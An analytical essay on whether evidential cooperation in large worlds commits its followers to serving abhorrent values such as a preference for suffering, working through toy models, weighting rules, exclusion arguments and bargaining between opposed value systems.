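# Must evidential cooperation in large worlds support values we find abhorrent?

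## How evidential cooperation works and where the objection arises

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory and ethics for agents who care about what happens everywhere, including in places too distant for their actions to reach. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) introduced it under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality" (MSR). A very large universe probably contains many agents who reason much as we do but want different things. We and these agents cannot affect each other. But if their reasoning resembles ours, our decision to promote their values is evidence that they will decide to promote ours, and everyone may benefit. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem among parties who are unsure of one another's values and circumstances.

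Some of those distant agents may want things we find appalling, such as the suffering of others. If cooperating means serving a compromise among everyone's values, it seems to mean serving theirs too. Whether it really does depends on the details of the mechanism.

### The donation game

Oesterheld explains the mechanism with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter writes to 20 people and asks each to reply with a single letter, C or D, without consulting the others. Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19 players, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own payoff. Each player cares only about her own bank balance, and Hofstadter tells them he picked them because they think alike about odd problems like this one.

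Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D. If all 20 reason that way, each gets $5, whereas if all 20 send C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38.

A causal decision theorist considers only what her act causes, and since her letter has no effect on the other players' letters, she sends D. An evidential decision theorist considers what she should expect given each choice. Because the players think alike, her sending C is a reason to expect more of the others to send C.

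The other players need not be her exact copies. Let p be the probability that another player sends C if she does, and q the probability that the other player sends C if she sends D. Her expected payoff is then 38p dollars from C and 5 + 38q dollars from D, so C is better if p exceeds q by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter calls cooperation on these grounds "superrationality". Oesterheld holds that it works under most non-causal decision theories, including evidential decision theory, but concedes that most philosophers seem to favor causal decision theory. ECL gives a strict causal decision theorist little reason to cooperate, so the objection to it hardly arises for them.

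### From twenty players to a large universe

The argument seldom has much force on Earth, because we usually know a lot about how other people behave and our own choice adds little to that evidence. We have no such knowledge of distant civilisations, and there may be so many of them that even a weak correlation is enough. Oesterheld gives the example of a billion correlated agents, meaning agents whose choices are evidence about ours because they reason in similar ways. If our cooperating is evidence that raises the probability of each agent cooperating by one percentage point, we should expect ten million more cooperators.

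The players now receive the fulfilment of their values in regions they will never see, instead of dollars. They have to care about what happens in those regions, because otherwise nobody there could benefit them. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives in a world where little of it remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which she values at 1, or bring about a society of happy people who make art and do science, which distant agents with wider interests value at 100. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art lives in a world that has plenty of it, but also has wars, loneliness and blood sports that she could reduce with little sacrifice. If the two reason alike, each has grounds to help the other's cause. An agent's gains from trade are how much more she would get, judged by her own values, if everyone cooperated than if nobody did.

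The agents who help us need not be the ones we help. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with reducing suffering, proposes helping whichever value system we can help most. We would do this expecting that whoever is best placed to help our own values will follow the same rule.

Nearly all of the benefit of ECL comes from agents with different values. Nguyen and Aldred show this in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* with a toy model of a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values. Each agent can either take $1 for its own values or have $3 split evenly among the values of all million agents. Your choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.002 if it shares your values and by 0.001 if it does not. Taking the dollar brings your values about $21 in expectation. Sharing brings them about $30,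 of which $29.70 comes from agents with other values. An agent who refused to cooperate with agents who have other values would therefore gain almost nothing from ECL.

### One weighted sum for everyone

With 20 players in identical positions it is obvious what cooperating amounts to. Distant agents have different resources and face different choices, so they need a common standard. Oesterheld's answer is that each should maximise, in its own part of the universe, the same compromise utility function. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes in such a way that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. If the participants' utility functions are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, the compromise has the form

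u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The number λᵢ is the weight of participant i.

This form follows from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that the participants and the compromise satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, and that the compromise ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every participant likes it at least as much. The compromise is then equivalent to a sum of the participants' utilities with non-negative weights. If each participant's utility is a sum of separate contributions from separate regions, the compromise splits up in the same way, and each participant can maximise the local part without knowing what the others are doing.

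Because no weight is negative, fulfilling a participant's values never by itself lowers an outcome's score. A distant sadist's satisfaction cannot lower the score of a world that contains a torture chamber, but everyone else's aversion does, through their own terms in the sum. The theorem does not fix the size of the weights, and Oesterheld points out that it even permits a positive weight for oneself and zero for everyone else. The argument for impartial weights is separate and rests chiefly on the claim that biased weights leave gains from trade unrealized.

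To show how far impartiality might reach, Oesterheld works through an idealised example. There are n agents whose decisions correlate perfectly. Each can either (a) produce b_own units of utility for itself or (b) produce b_other units for each of k participants picked at random. If you choose (a), so does everyone, and you get b_own. If you choose (b), so does everyone, and each of the n acts has a chance of k/n of including you among its beneficiaries. You can then expect n × (k/n) × b_other = k × b_other. So you should help the others whenever

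k × b_other > b_own.

With k = 1, your own values get no priority, so you should help a stranger's values whenever you can do so even slightly more efficiently than you can help your own.

Oesterheld acknowledges that the example is unrealistic. One simplifying assumption is that the agents' goals are orthogonal, so that a benefit to one value system is neutral in expectation for every other. This is a fair approximation for someone who likes art and someone who likes science, but it is false of abhorrent values, by which I mean values whose fulfilment the agent deciding whether to cooperate regards as very bad. When a pro-suffering agent gets what it wants, an opponent of suffering loses. In Nguyen and Aldred's toy model, too, money that goes to other agents' values counts as neither good nor bad for you.

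The calculation can be extended to opposed values, although this extension is not Oesterheld's own. Let a share s of the participants have your values and a share h have values you abhor, and let each unit of utility that the latter gain reduce your utility by c units. If everyone chooses (a), the total as you value it is n × b_own × (s − hc). If everyone chooses (b), it is n × k × b_other × (s − hc). The old rule holds as long as s is greater than hc, but it reverses if hc is greater, because anything that makes everyone's values easier to fulfil then does more harm through the abhorrent values than good through yours. Option (b) is admittedly a crude policy of helping at random, and a compromise based on each act's effects on everyone could do better. But the rule of helping whenever it is efficient does not carry over to opposed values without further argument.

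### The objection

The worry can now take the form of an argument:

1. Our choices correlate with those of distant agents whose values differ from ours.
2. The best policy for all of these agents, ourselves included, is to maximise one weighted sum of everyone's utility functions.
3. The weights in that sum do not depend on whether we morally approve of the values.
4. Some of the correlated agents hold abhorrent values.
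5. So we should sometimes do what those values favour.

ECL has value only if premise 1 holds, as the toy model showed. But DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, suspects that agents' decisions correlate far more with those of agents who share their values. Premise 2 is Oesterheld's central claim, and premise 3 is what impartiality seems to mean. Premise 4 is a guess about the universe. A large enough universe plausibly contains some agents who want others to suffer, but it is harder to say whether many of them reason as we do.

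The four premises do not by themselves entail (5). A value can have positive weight and never change a decision, because other terms in the sum always outweigh it. So (5) also requires some choice in which the abhorrent values change the decision. Someone who finds (5) intolerable may take the argument as a refutation of ECL, and will then want to give up premise 2 or 3. A proponent may instead accept (5) and try to show that "sometimes" covers very few cases.

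People discussing ECL have largely overlooked this argument. Nguyen and Aldred write that they know of no public critiques of ECL. The companion list of objections, *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, does not include this argument, and its commenters argue about correlation and whether agents can commit to a compromise.

The closest thing to a forerunner is *Babyeater's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The title alludes to a science-fiction story by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which humans meet an alien species that eats its own children and considers this virtuous. In the post's example, ten worlds each have a different utility function, and the functions are rivals. A world that pursues its own function scores 10 by that function and 1 by each of the other nine, while a world that compromises scores 3 by all ten. Each function's total across the ten worlds is therefore 10 + 9 =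 19 if every world pursues its own function, and 30 if every world compromises. The post ends with the question of whether anyone else finds this result worrying.

The question is good, but the example's numbers make it easier than it should be. Every strategy scores above zero by everyone's values, so no world does anything that another would consider an atrocity. One commenter doubted that a strategy worth three tenths of the optimum could exist for every utility function. Another thought that humanity in particular could lose much more than it could gain from acausal trade, but was thinking of blackmail rather than the content of alien values. No named critic makes the five-step argument in these exchanges.

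A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, a post about norms that distant civilisations might share, comes close to premises 2 and 3. The commenter says that ECL implies a single optimal compromise morality, so one's own values should guide one's actions "only to a very minor degree". The commenter offers this as an interesting observation, but it begins to look like a problem if the compromise includes abhorrent values.

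### What "support" might mean

Whether ECL requires us to support abhorrent values depends on what supporting a value involves.

Supporting a value might mean giving it some weight, by including its utility function in the sum with a λ above zero. This doesn't commit anyone to any particular act. Suppose pro-suffering values have a weight of 1 and values opposed to suffering have a weight of 99, and an act of cruelty scores +10 under the first and −10 under the second. The weighted total is (1 × 10) + (99 × −10) = −980, so no participant carries out the act.

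Supporting a value might mean giving up some efforts to thwart it. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* sketches a realistic compromise in which proponents of a value system refrain from some interventions they would have favoured before taking up ECL, because those interventions would leave other participants worse off. If this restraint extended to abhorrent values, an opponent of suffering might have to leave some suffering unprevented.

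Support might also mean actively producing what the value favours, which for pro-suffering values means making someone suffer. CLR allows that a participant's comparative advantage could lie in work that is neutral or even negative by their own values, but adds that they would need to be particularly confident that the whole scheme works before doing it. Its example is an intervention that is slightly negative for the person who carries it out, which is far from cruelty, but nothing in the general form of the compromise separates the two.

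All of this is different from endorsing the value, which would mean thinking its fulfilment good. A participant in ECL keeps its own values and maximises the compromise because it expects to serve those values best that way. Someone who drives a political opponent to the polling station, under an agreement that others will do the same for her side, has not changed her mind about the election. This distinction answers the charge that ECL would corrupt our moral beliefs, but it would not reduce the suffering of anyone a cooperator harmed. The objection is therefore strongest against actively producing what an abhorrent value favours. It has some force against leaving such values unhindered, and very little against giving them a weight that never changes what anybody does.

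## Whether the compromise may leave out values one abhors

A compromise could avoid the objection by giving abhorrent values a weight of zero. Harsanyi's theorem permits this, since it requires only that no weight be negative. An opponent of suffering could then cooperate with distant artists and scientists and ignore the sadists. But her choice of weights correlates with the decisions of other agents, so if she leaves out the values she finds worst, she has to consider which values others would leave out.

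### The case for impartial weights

Oesterheld starts with a milder bias, in which you give everyone some weight but give more to your own values and to values compatible with them. You should then expect agents with other values to favour their own too. He imagines two agents in symmetrical positions, each of whom can take x units of utility for herself or give x + ε to the other, where ε > 0. If both give, each gets x + ε instead of x. But an agent who counts her own utility double will keep x unless x + ε is more than 2x. With x = 10 and ε = 5, two such agents keep 10 each when they could have had 15 each. They would have reason to keep trading until their weights were impartial. Oesterheld is only moderately confident that every biased compromise misses out on gains in this way, and he has no formal proof.

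This example, too, assumes that a gift to one value system is neutral for the others. So it gives us a reason not to favour ourselves over agents whose goals merely differ from ours, but it doesn't show that we must give a sadist positive weight.

Oesterheld's argument about exclusion bears more directly on the sadist. It comes up in his discussion of how to put different utility functions on a common scale. Multiplying a utility function by 100 doesn't change the preferences it represents, so adding up several functions requires a rule for scaling them. One familiar rule sets each participant's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. Oesterheld objects that some participants could do worse under this rule than with no compromise. A millionaire, for example, might have to devote half her resources to a beggar's wishes and get little in return. Someone who knew that the rule favoured her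 might adopt it anyway, hoping that the losers would still cooperate on some other terms. But he thinks that if we use tricks like this to exclude others, we have evidence that others exclude us. He suggests weights that give every participant the same expected gains from the compromise, perhaps in proportion to the resources each value system contributes. Moral approval plays no part in that standard, which is the best support for premise 3.

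This argument shows that excluding values has a downside, but Oesterheld doesn't estimate how large it is. That depends on which values others would exclude if they reasoned as we do, and some of them may well abhor ours. Humans raise and kill billions of animals for food, so a civilisation that cared about animals as much as about its own members might find human values hard to support. Efforts to reduce suffering could also be abhorrent to some. Oesterheld, whose own values give priority to preventing suffering, discusses the idea that concern for wild animals could favour intervening in nature or even destroying habitats. A deep ecologist, who values nature for its own sake, could find that appalling.

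### Explaining the sadism away

Oesterheld rejects limiting the compromise to moral views, a restriction that might exclude sadism as a mere appetite. He counts his preference for world peace as moral and his preference for bananas over carrots as non-moral, but both guide his choices, and he would include every preference that guides an agent's actions. If we take all such preferences of other agents into account, we should expect them to do the same with ours, which is by definition what the preferences that guide us favour. The restriction would also fail to exclude some abhorrent values, such as a sincere moral doctrine that the wicked ought to suffer forever.

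Human sadists may be less of a problem than this suggests. Oesterheld notes that many probably recognise their urges as wrong and struggle to control them. It is unclear whether such people would see more suffering in a distant galaxy as a benefit.

One could also idealise a sadist's preferences by asking what he would want if he were better informed. In Oesterheld's example, a thirsty woman asks to drink from a glass without knowing that the water is poisoned. Her idealised preference is not to drink. Some abhorrent values might disappear in the same way. A man who wants heretics tortured because he believes that it saves their souls may stop wanting it when he learns that it doesn't.

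When we idealise other people's values, we risk concluding that they would agree with us. Oesterheld admits he is tempted to think environmentalists would come round to his view of nature if they properly understood evolution and the suffering of wild animals. But environmentalists might reason that he has never contemplated the natural world in all its complexity, and conclude that leaving nature untouched is in his idealised interest. He would not want them to treat his values like that. He therefore idealises an agent's values only in ways that agent would accept, though he concedes that these are very difficult to identify. Under this rule, a well-informed sadist who regards conversion to kindness as brainwashing still counts as a sadist in the compromise.

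### Grounds that do not rest on disapproval

There are other reasons for leaving an agent out. Oesterheld is happy to exclude anyone who does not cooperate on the basis of correlated decisions. Those who do cooperate on this basis know that the exclusion won't affect them, so they lose nothing if others adopt the same rule. We therefore don't have to give weight to the values of a sadist who follows causal decision theory.

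Participants must also care about states of the world, not just their own experiences or actions, and their concern must extend to regions as distant as ours. This requirement excludes many of the sadists who first come to mind, although Oesterheld does not draw that conclusion. In one of his examples, 20 sadists play the donation game to win hours in which they may torture a slave, and they "draw pleasure only from torturing others". Such people gain nothing from suffering in a place they will never see. The remaining agents want suffering to exist regardless of who inflicts it or whether they witness it.

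We must also be able to help. Oesterheld invents the Namuhs, who care only about their own species and whose bodies could not exist under our laws of physics. We cannot help them, and we could not help a similar species that wanted only its own members to suffer. Finally, there must be gains from trade. In another of his examples, a queen wants only paperclips, a king in another universe wants only staples, and each has 100 tons of steel. Each ton that one ruler uses for the other's goal is a ton lost to their own, so they have no reason to cooperate. Agents with fully opposed values are in a similar position.

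Some agents may count for less without dropping out altogether. Suppose two agents can each keep b_own or give the other b_other. Let p and q again be the probabilities that the other cooperates if you do and if you don't. Giving is then worthwhile if

b_other > b_own / (p − q).

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the gain from receiving the gift must be at least five thirds of the loss from giving it. If a sadist's reasoning resembled ours so little that p − q was 0.01, the gain would have to be at least 100 times the loss. Oesterheld leaves open whether the result holds for larger and more complicated networks of agents.

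We cannot exclude an agent, even a sadist, just because he is too weak or too badly placed to help us in return. Oesterheld describes a man called Luca who believes that no computation can be conscious, and so does not care what happens in universes that a computer could simulate. The inhabitants of those universes can do nothing for him. He still has reason to help them, because if he does, that is evidence that agents he cannot help will help him.

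An agent could accept all of these grounds without knowing her own values. The rule "leave out pro-suffering values" may differ in this respect, even though it doesn't mention anyone in particular. CLR warns against mistaking the rule one professes for the rule one actually follows. If I adopt this rule because suffering is what I hate most, I am actually following the rule "leave out what I hate most", and I should expect correlated agents to leave out what they hate most.

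A more promising rule would be to leave out any values that nearly all participants regard as very bad. This rule doesn't depend on any particular agent's disapproval, and an agent ignorant of her own values would probably expect them to be included. Oesterheld would be wary even of this. He considers it risky to exclude anyone except non-cooperators, because if we look for rules that benefit us at others' expense, we have reason to believe that they are doing the same. The rule would also deprive the remaining participants of the excluded agents' help. Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, looks for a joint policy that every participant expects to benefit from by its own values and that shares the gains fairly. A sadist whose values everyone ignores has no reason to follow such a policy.

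### How much exclusion costs

Losing that help may not matter much. CLR points out that an extra participant adds a helper but also adds someone to help, so each participant gets a smaller share of each helper's effort.

The toy model in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* can be used to illustrate this, although the following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose that each agent stops giving to 10% of the recipients and is itself dropped by 10% of the givers. Each giver now splits $3 among 900,000 agents instead of a million, so a recipient gets 1/0.9 times as much from each remaining giver, but has only 0.9 times as many givers. Each agent therefore receives the same amount on average as before, because 0.9 × 1/0.9 = 1.

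This assumes that a cooperator still produces $3 of value after dropping a tenth of the recipients. If the excluded agents are the ones everyone could have helped with the fewest resources, the $3 will shrink and all will lose. The loss from mutual exclusion therefore depends on the gains from trade with the agents left out.

Some agents could also be excluded more than others. Suppose every agent drops the 10% whose values it most abhors, and a fraction *a* of the agents with other values drop you. If your influence on the other agents is unchanged, cooperating brings your values about 33 × (1 − *a*) + 0.70 dollars, compared with about $21 if you take $1 for yourself. If *a* is 10%, you get about $30, as before. Cooperating becomes the worse choice only when *a* is greater than about 38%. In this model, then, even if everyone leaves out the values they abhor, cooperation is still worthwhile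 for anyone whose values are not widely loathed. Pro-suffering agents would probably have no reason to stay. These figures don't count the harm that a sadist's gains would do if the sadist were included.

### Whether correlation extends across values

All of this assumes that pro-suffering agents' decisions correlate with ours. If they don't, we may leave these agents out as we would any non-cooperator, whether or not we disapprove of their values.

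Oesterheld argues that an agent's values and its decision theory are largely independent. The 20 sadists in his donation game have the same reason to cooperate as people playing for money, because if they all cooperate, each gets to spend more hours torturing. The moral choice would be to defect, but a decision theory is about how to reach one's goals, whatever they are. He also notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik both take non-causal considerations seriously in decision theory but have very different values. He allows that values and decision theories may be correlated to some extent across the universe, but thinks it very unlikely that the correlation is strong enough to make cooperation much less important.

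*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* gives a reason to expect agents who want different things to reason similarly. If there is one correct way to reason, agents should converge on it. If there isn't, successful agents should still tend to reason in similarly effective ways. The paper acknowledges that this is contested.

Agents with different values usually face different options as well, so it may be unclear what it would mean for them to make the same decision. The same authors answer with an example of three agents who know that they reason alike:

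| Agent | Can keep | Or can give |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $4 to B |
| B | $1 | $5 to C |
| C | $2 | $7 to A |

A gives by clapping her hands, B by whirring her antenna and C by stamping her wheel. A can still see her choice as between keeping and giving, and expect C to see the choice the same way. If she gives, she should expect C to give too, which is worth $7 to her. If she keeps her dollar, she should expect to have only that dollar. An opponent of suffering and a sadist might likewise both face the abstract question of whether to cooperate with others who reason as they do.

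But an agent's values may affect how it answers that question. CLR notes that some value systems are rarer, less well known, or harder to benefit than others, so their holders may reach different conclusions about whether to cooperate. CLR thinks these differences make cooperation messier but still possible. They could matter more for pro-suffering agents. A sadist who expects nearly everyone to oppose him can hope to gain less from a compromise than an art lover can, so the two may face different decisions.

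DiGiovanni suspects more generally that correlation is much weaker between agents with different values, and he sketches a model of decision-making to support this. He is sceptical that ECL should guide the actions of humans and early AI systems, and thinks the same probably goes for advanced superintelligences.

The toy model indicates how large the difference would have to be. If your influence on agents with your values stays at 0.002 and your influence on each of the 990,000 others is r, cooperating with nobody excluded brings your values about 0.63 + 29,700 × r dollars. At the original r = 0.001 this is $30.33, more than the $21 from defecting. The two are equal when r is about 0.0007, and at r = 0.0005 cooperating brings only $15.48. This threshold is also an extension of the published model. So DiGiovanni's argument doesn't need correlation across values to vanish, only to fall to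 about a third of the correlation between agents who share values.

The factor of three comes from the assumption that a cooperator produces $3 by giving up $1. If she could produce $10, cooperation would be worthwhile as long as her influence on others was more than about a tenth of her influence on agents who share her values. So ECL can still work when the difference in correlation is large, but only if the gains from trade are also large.

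DiGiovanni's claim excludes too much for someone who wants to keep ECL but leave out the sadists. Weak correlation with everyone who has different values would also rule out the artists and scientists, and most of the gains would be lost. It would suit this person better if only the sadists failed to correlate with us. If 100,000 of the million agents were pro-suffering and our choice gave us no evidence about theirs, cooperating would still yield about $27, even if we kept giving them their share. A sadist's poor prospects in any compromise are some reason to expect this pattern, but not a strong one, because other unpopular or hard-to-benefit values would have similar prospects, including some that we don't abhor.

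### Refusing on principle

Someone might accept every step so far and still refuse to take part in cruelty, whatever distant agents would do in return. Oesterheld says his arguments appeal to the consequentialist part of a person's values, the part concerned with what happens in the world, and he thinks most people have such a part. In a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, only 23.6% called themselves consequentialists, while 44.1% chose deontology, which centres on duties and rules, or virtue ethics, which centres on character. But 68.2% would pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Oesterheld thinks most defenders of rule-based ethics would see some appeal in reducing torture in the multiverse, even indirectly. People who would never kill also tend to want others to commit fewer murders.

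This gives the person who refuses a reason to want the cooperation to happen, but not permission to do the forbidden thing herself. Someone who will not torture one person to save five others from torture has already considered good consequences and found them insufficient, and placing the consequences in another galaxy makes little difference. Oesterheld himself doubts that many consequentialists could bring themselves to torture anyone, even if they were confident it would be for the best.

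She need not reject ECL altogether, though. She can serve other agents' values wherever her principles allow, under the rule that nobody has to do what their own principles forbid. An agent could accept that rule without knowing what her principles were, so it is not an exception made just for her. But this can work against her, because she should expect others to invoke the rule too. If she wants less suffering among wild animals, a distant agent who believes nature must not be interfered with will decline to intervene for her.

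## What a compromise between opposed values would do

If some agents with abhorrent values reason as we do, and we have found no impartial reason to exclude them, premise 2 of the objection implies that the best policy for everyone, including us, is to maximise a weighted sum that includes their values. This is plausible only if everyone gains from that policy, but agents who want opposite things may have nothing to offer each other.

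### Zero-sum cases and cancellation

Oesterheld expects zero-sum cases like that of his paperclip queen and staple king to be rare, because most resources serve one goal better than another. If the queen's steel made better staples and the king's made better paperclips, each should make what the other wants. But differences in efficiency don't help two agents who care only about the same quantity and want it to move in opposite directions. Suppose A wants only to minimize suffering and S wants only to maximize it. Any deal that changes the total amount of suffering makes one of them worse off.

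Even fierce opponents can trade if they care about more than one thing, as most agents do. In an example from the philosopher Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015), Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. The donations would roughly cancel out, so both prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. Even if each thinks their own side's charity is twice as effective as the other's, the two donations together are worth only as much to each of them as $500 for their own side. They should still trade if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to their own side's charity.

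Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, quotes an earlier version of Ord's proposal and wonders why no organisation arranges such swaps. He suggests that each side may overestimate its own effectiveness, or that the two sides' work may not exactly cancel out. Oesterheld turns the proposal into a rule of thumb for ECL that when cooperators are split about evenly on an issue, none of them should act on their view of it.

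This rule is awkward for A and S. Suppose that both also like art. A stops spending money on preventing suffering in her world, S stops spending money on causing it in its own, and both fund art instead. If their efforts were equally effective, the total amount of suffering stays the same and there is more art. But the people A would have helped now go without help, and the people S has spared live in another world. So even cancellation requires A to leave some suffering unprevented, though she need only withdraw as much as S does. Ord notes that if Christopher had planned to give $10,000 to gun control, he could cancel $1,000 of it against Rebecca's donation and still give the other $9,000.

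### A deal that only one side wants

Numbers make it easier to see when a compromise would require more than this. Neither of the two main cases below comes from the ECL literature.

In case one, a unit of suffering is worth −1 to A and +5 to S. The sum is +4, so a compromise that maximizes the unweighted sum of their utilities would require A to produce suffering. S would change nothing, since S would produce suffering anyway. A would lose 1 for every unit she produced and get nothing in return, so she has no reason to join, however closely her reasoning resembles S's.

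The +5 is also arbitrary, because utility functions have no natural scale. We could represent the same preferences by giving S +0.5 per unit, and maximizing the sum would then mean producing no suffering. S would then have no reason to join. Changing the weights doesn't help. On the original scale, if A's weight is less than five times S's, everyone should produce suffering and A loses. If it is more than five times S's, nobody should and S loses. At exactly five times, the weighted sum is zero whatever anyone does, so both can carry on as before. Premise 2 is then true of A and S only because maximizing this sum never requires them to change what they do.

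Oesterheld's condition that everyone should expect equal gains rules out the unweighted compromise. On the simplest reading, it means that

E[uᵢ | compromise] − E[uᵢ | no compromise]

is equal for all i. In case one, the only gains that A and S could share equally are zero.

Oesterheld leaves open whether the comparison should instead be with what would happen if only this participant stayed out. The condition still requires a common scale for measuring gains. But he argues that a mistake in the scale does less harm than a mistake in adding up raw utilities, because it affects how the participants divide the gains, not whether everyone gets some.

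Range normalisation, the rule that sets each participant's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, can violate the condition even when everyone has equal resources. Oesterheld imagines one agent who cares mostly about an outcome he can hardly ever bring about, and another who divides all outcomes into good and bad. Everyday decisions barely change the first agent's score but can move the second's from 0 to 1, so the sum nearly always favours the second. A could easily be in the first agent's position. Suppose that a rare catastrophe is worth −99 to her and a unit of ordinary suffering −1, while S cares only about whether that unit occurs. After normalisation, the unit lowers A's score by 0.01 and raises S's by 1, so under the compromise A should produce it.

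Treutlein finds a similar fault in variance normalisation, which rescales utilities so that every participant's have the same variance across the possible outcomes. In his example, one player can give up 1 to provide the other with 3, but the other can do nothing for the first beyond what they would have done anyway. Their utilities already have the same variance, so the rule requires the first player to give up the 1. This is case one with a 3 in place of the 5. He proposes first choosing an outcome that benefits everyone and then working out which weights correspond to it. He proves that participants whose options vary smoothly will miss some gains if they maximise different weighted sums, so a shared sum is still needed. Premise 2 therefore still holds, but the weights depend on what each participant would get without the compromise. Premise 3 can hold too, since those weights still don't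 depend on moral approval.

A might still lose by including S in a larger compromise. If she gains 20 from artists and scientists and loses 1 to S, her net gain is 19, but she would gain 20 without S. Treutlein calls a compromise coalitionally stable if no subgroup could make all its members better off by cooperating only among themselves. In one of his examples, two players can secure 5 each as a pair. A standard bargaining rule gives them only 4.33 each, and gives 5.67 to a third player who can do little for them, so the pair has reason to leave. He proves that a stable outcome always exists if utilities are sums of separate contributions and outsiders make no threats. An S with nothing to offer resembles the third player, so it could claim little in a stable compromise. It is not obvious how to reconcile this with Oesterheld's view that we should also help agents who cannot help us.

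### A deal that both sides want

Opponents often differ in what they care about most. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing for control of the future with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat 0, so a fight with even odds is worth 50 to each. If the welfarists instead settle for removing 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects, each side might get about 60.

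In case two, A and S have different priorities about two kinds of suffering. A values a unit of the first kind at −1 and a unit of the second at −10, while S values them at +5 and +2. For example, S might think that wrongdoers ought to feel humiliated, and care much less about whether they are in agony. Without a deal, S produces both kinds and A produces neither. If A allows one unit of the first kind and S forgoes one unit of the second, A gains 10 − 1 = 9 and S gains 5 − 2 = 3.

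Every weighted sum in which neither party counts more than five times as much as the other favours allowing the first kind and forgoing the second. The terms of the exchange are less certain. Both sides gain as long as A allows between 0.4 and 10 units of the first kind for each unit of the second that S gives up:

| Units A allows per unit S forgoes | A's gain | S's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6 | 0 |
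| 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5.2 | 4.8 | 24 |
| 10 | 0 | 48 |

If we take both scales at face value, the equal-gains condition requires A to allow two units. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the participants' gains, requires her to allow 5.2 units, however we scale the utilities. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution might stand out to agents who have to settle on the same compromise without communicating. If he is right, A would have to allow 2.6 times as much suffering of the first kind as under equal gains.

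These figures assume that S certainly cooperates if A does. Finnveden derives a more general condition for large worlds, where each side consists of many agents. If A adopts the deal, that is evidence that others with her values will adopt it too, which is a cost to her, and evidence that agents like S will, which is a benefit. Let c_AS be the increase in the probability of an agent like S following the deal if A does, and define c_SA, c_AA and c_SS in the same way. Let g be what each side gains from the other's part of the deal and l what it loses from its own. If one side can adjust the size of its contribution, acceptable terms exist whenever

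(c_AS × c_SA) / (c_AA × c_SS) × (g_A × g_S) / (l_A × l_S) > 1.

In case two, the second fraction is (10 × 5) / (1 × 2) = 25. So if correlation across values is the same fraction of correlation within values for both sides, that fraction must be more than one fifth. For a one-for-one exchange between equally numerous sides, A would need a fraction of only one tenth, but S would need two fifths. If, as DiGiovanni suspects, agents correlate much more with those who share their values, this deal may fail. S would drop out first, and A would then have no reason to allow anything.

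When the deal does work, A should, under ECL, allow something she abhors, so the objection's conclusion is true as worded. But she accepts the deal because, by her own measure, it leaves less of what she abhors. If she would let one unit of the first kind happen on Earth to prevent a unit of the second, she can hardly object to the same exchange because S lives far away. Tomasik describes a similar political compromise, in which campaigners for robot welfare want to ban a training algorithm that makes robots suffer but settle for a law that permits it only when a company shows an ethics committee a clear need. Few people would say these campaigners had come to approve of robot suffering, and Tomasik stresses that one can compromise without giving the other side's aims any moral weight.

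The campaigners can at least check whether companies obey the law, but A will never observe S's restraint. She sees only the suffering she has allowed. If she is wrong about the correlation, or about what S would otherwise have done, people have suffered for nothing. The people who suffer are also not the people who are spared. Case two is therefore a good answer to the charge that ECL turns A against her own values if she judges outcomes by adding up suffering, but a much weaker one if she thinks that we may not sacrifice one person for another.

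### Baselines and threats

A gains 9 only because S was about to produce the second kind of suffering. In effect, she is giving S something in exchange for not producing it, which could be a fair trade or a response to extortion.

In case two, S would have produced that suffering for its own sake. Suppose instead that S doesn't want it and would lose 1 by producing a unit. Left alone, S wouldn't produce any. If our baseline is a world in which S produces it unless A cooperates, then S's restraint is worth 10 to A, and she seems to gain even if she allows several units of the first kind of suffering in return. But compared with what S would have done if left alone, she only loses, as in case one.

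Treutlein considers both sorts of baseline. The more natural one is the outcome in which each participant pursues its own values. The other is John Nash's "threat point", in which the participants choose their fallback actions to strengthen their bargaining positions. In Treutlein's example, two players who pursue their own interests get 3 each. One of them can reduce the other's payoff to −3 while lowering her own by only 1. Starting from 3 each, the Nash solution gives both players 4. Starting from the threat point, it gives the threatened player 2.5 and the other 4.75, so the threatened player is worse off than if nobody had bargained.

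Evidential reasoning does not rule out such an outcome. Treutlein proves that participants could hold beliefs about one another that make going along with it the best choice for each in expectation. But he thinks threats plausibly matter less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, because nobody actually issues one. He also finds it reasonable to assume that rational agents should not give in to coercion.

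ECL suggests another reason to refuse, although Treutlein does not give it. A's choice of baseline is evidence about which baselines other agents use. If she rewards S for dropping harms that it would adopt only as leverage, she should expect more agents to look for leverage. According to Forethought's essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a future in which groups carry out threats could end up worse than nothing.

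A may also be unable to make the others accept the natural baseline. Finnveden describes a game in which i and j can each pay $1 to give the other $3, but each payment also costs a third player, k, $1. If both pay, i and j gain $2 each and k loses $2. Player k would prefer that nobody cooperated, but i and j have no reason to care. k can also pay $1 to give i and j $1 each. If all three pay, their combined net gain is only $3, so i and j cannot compensate k for its losses and still keep $2 each.

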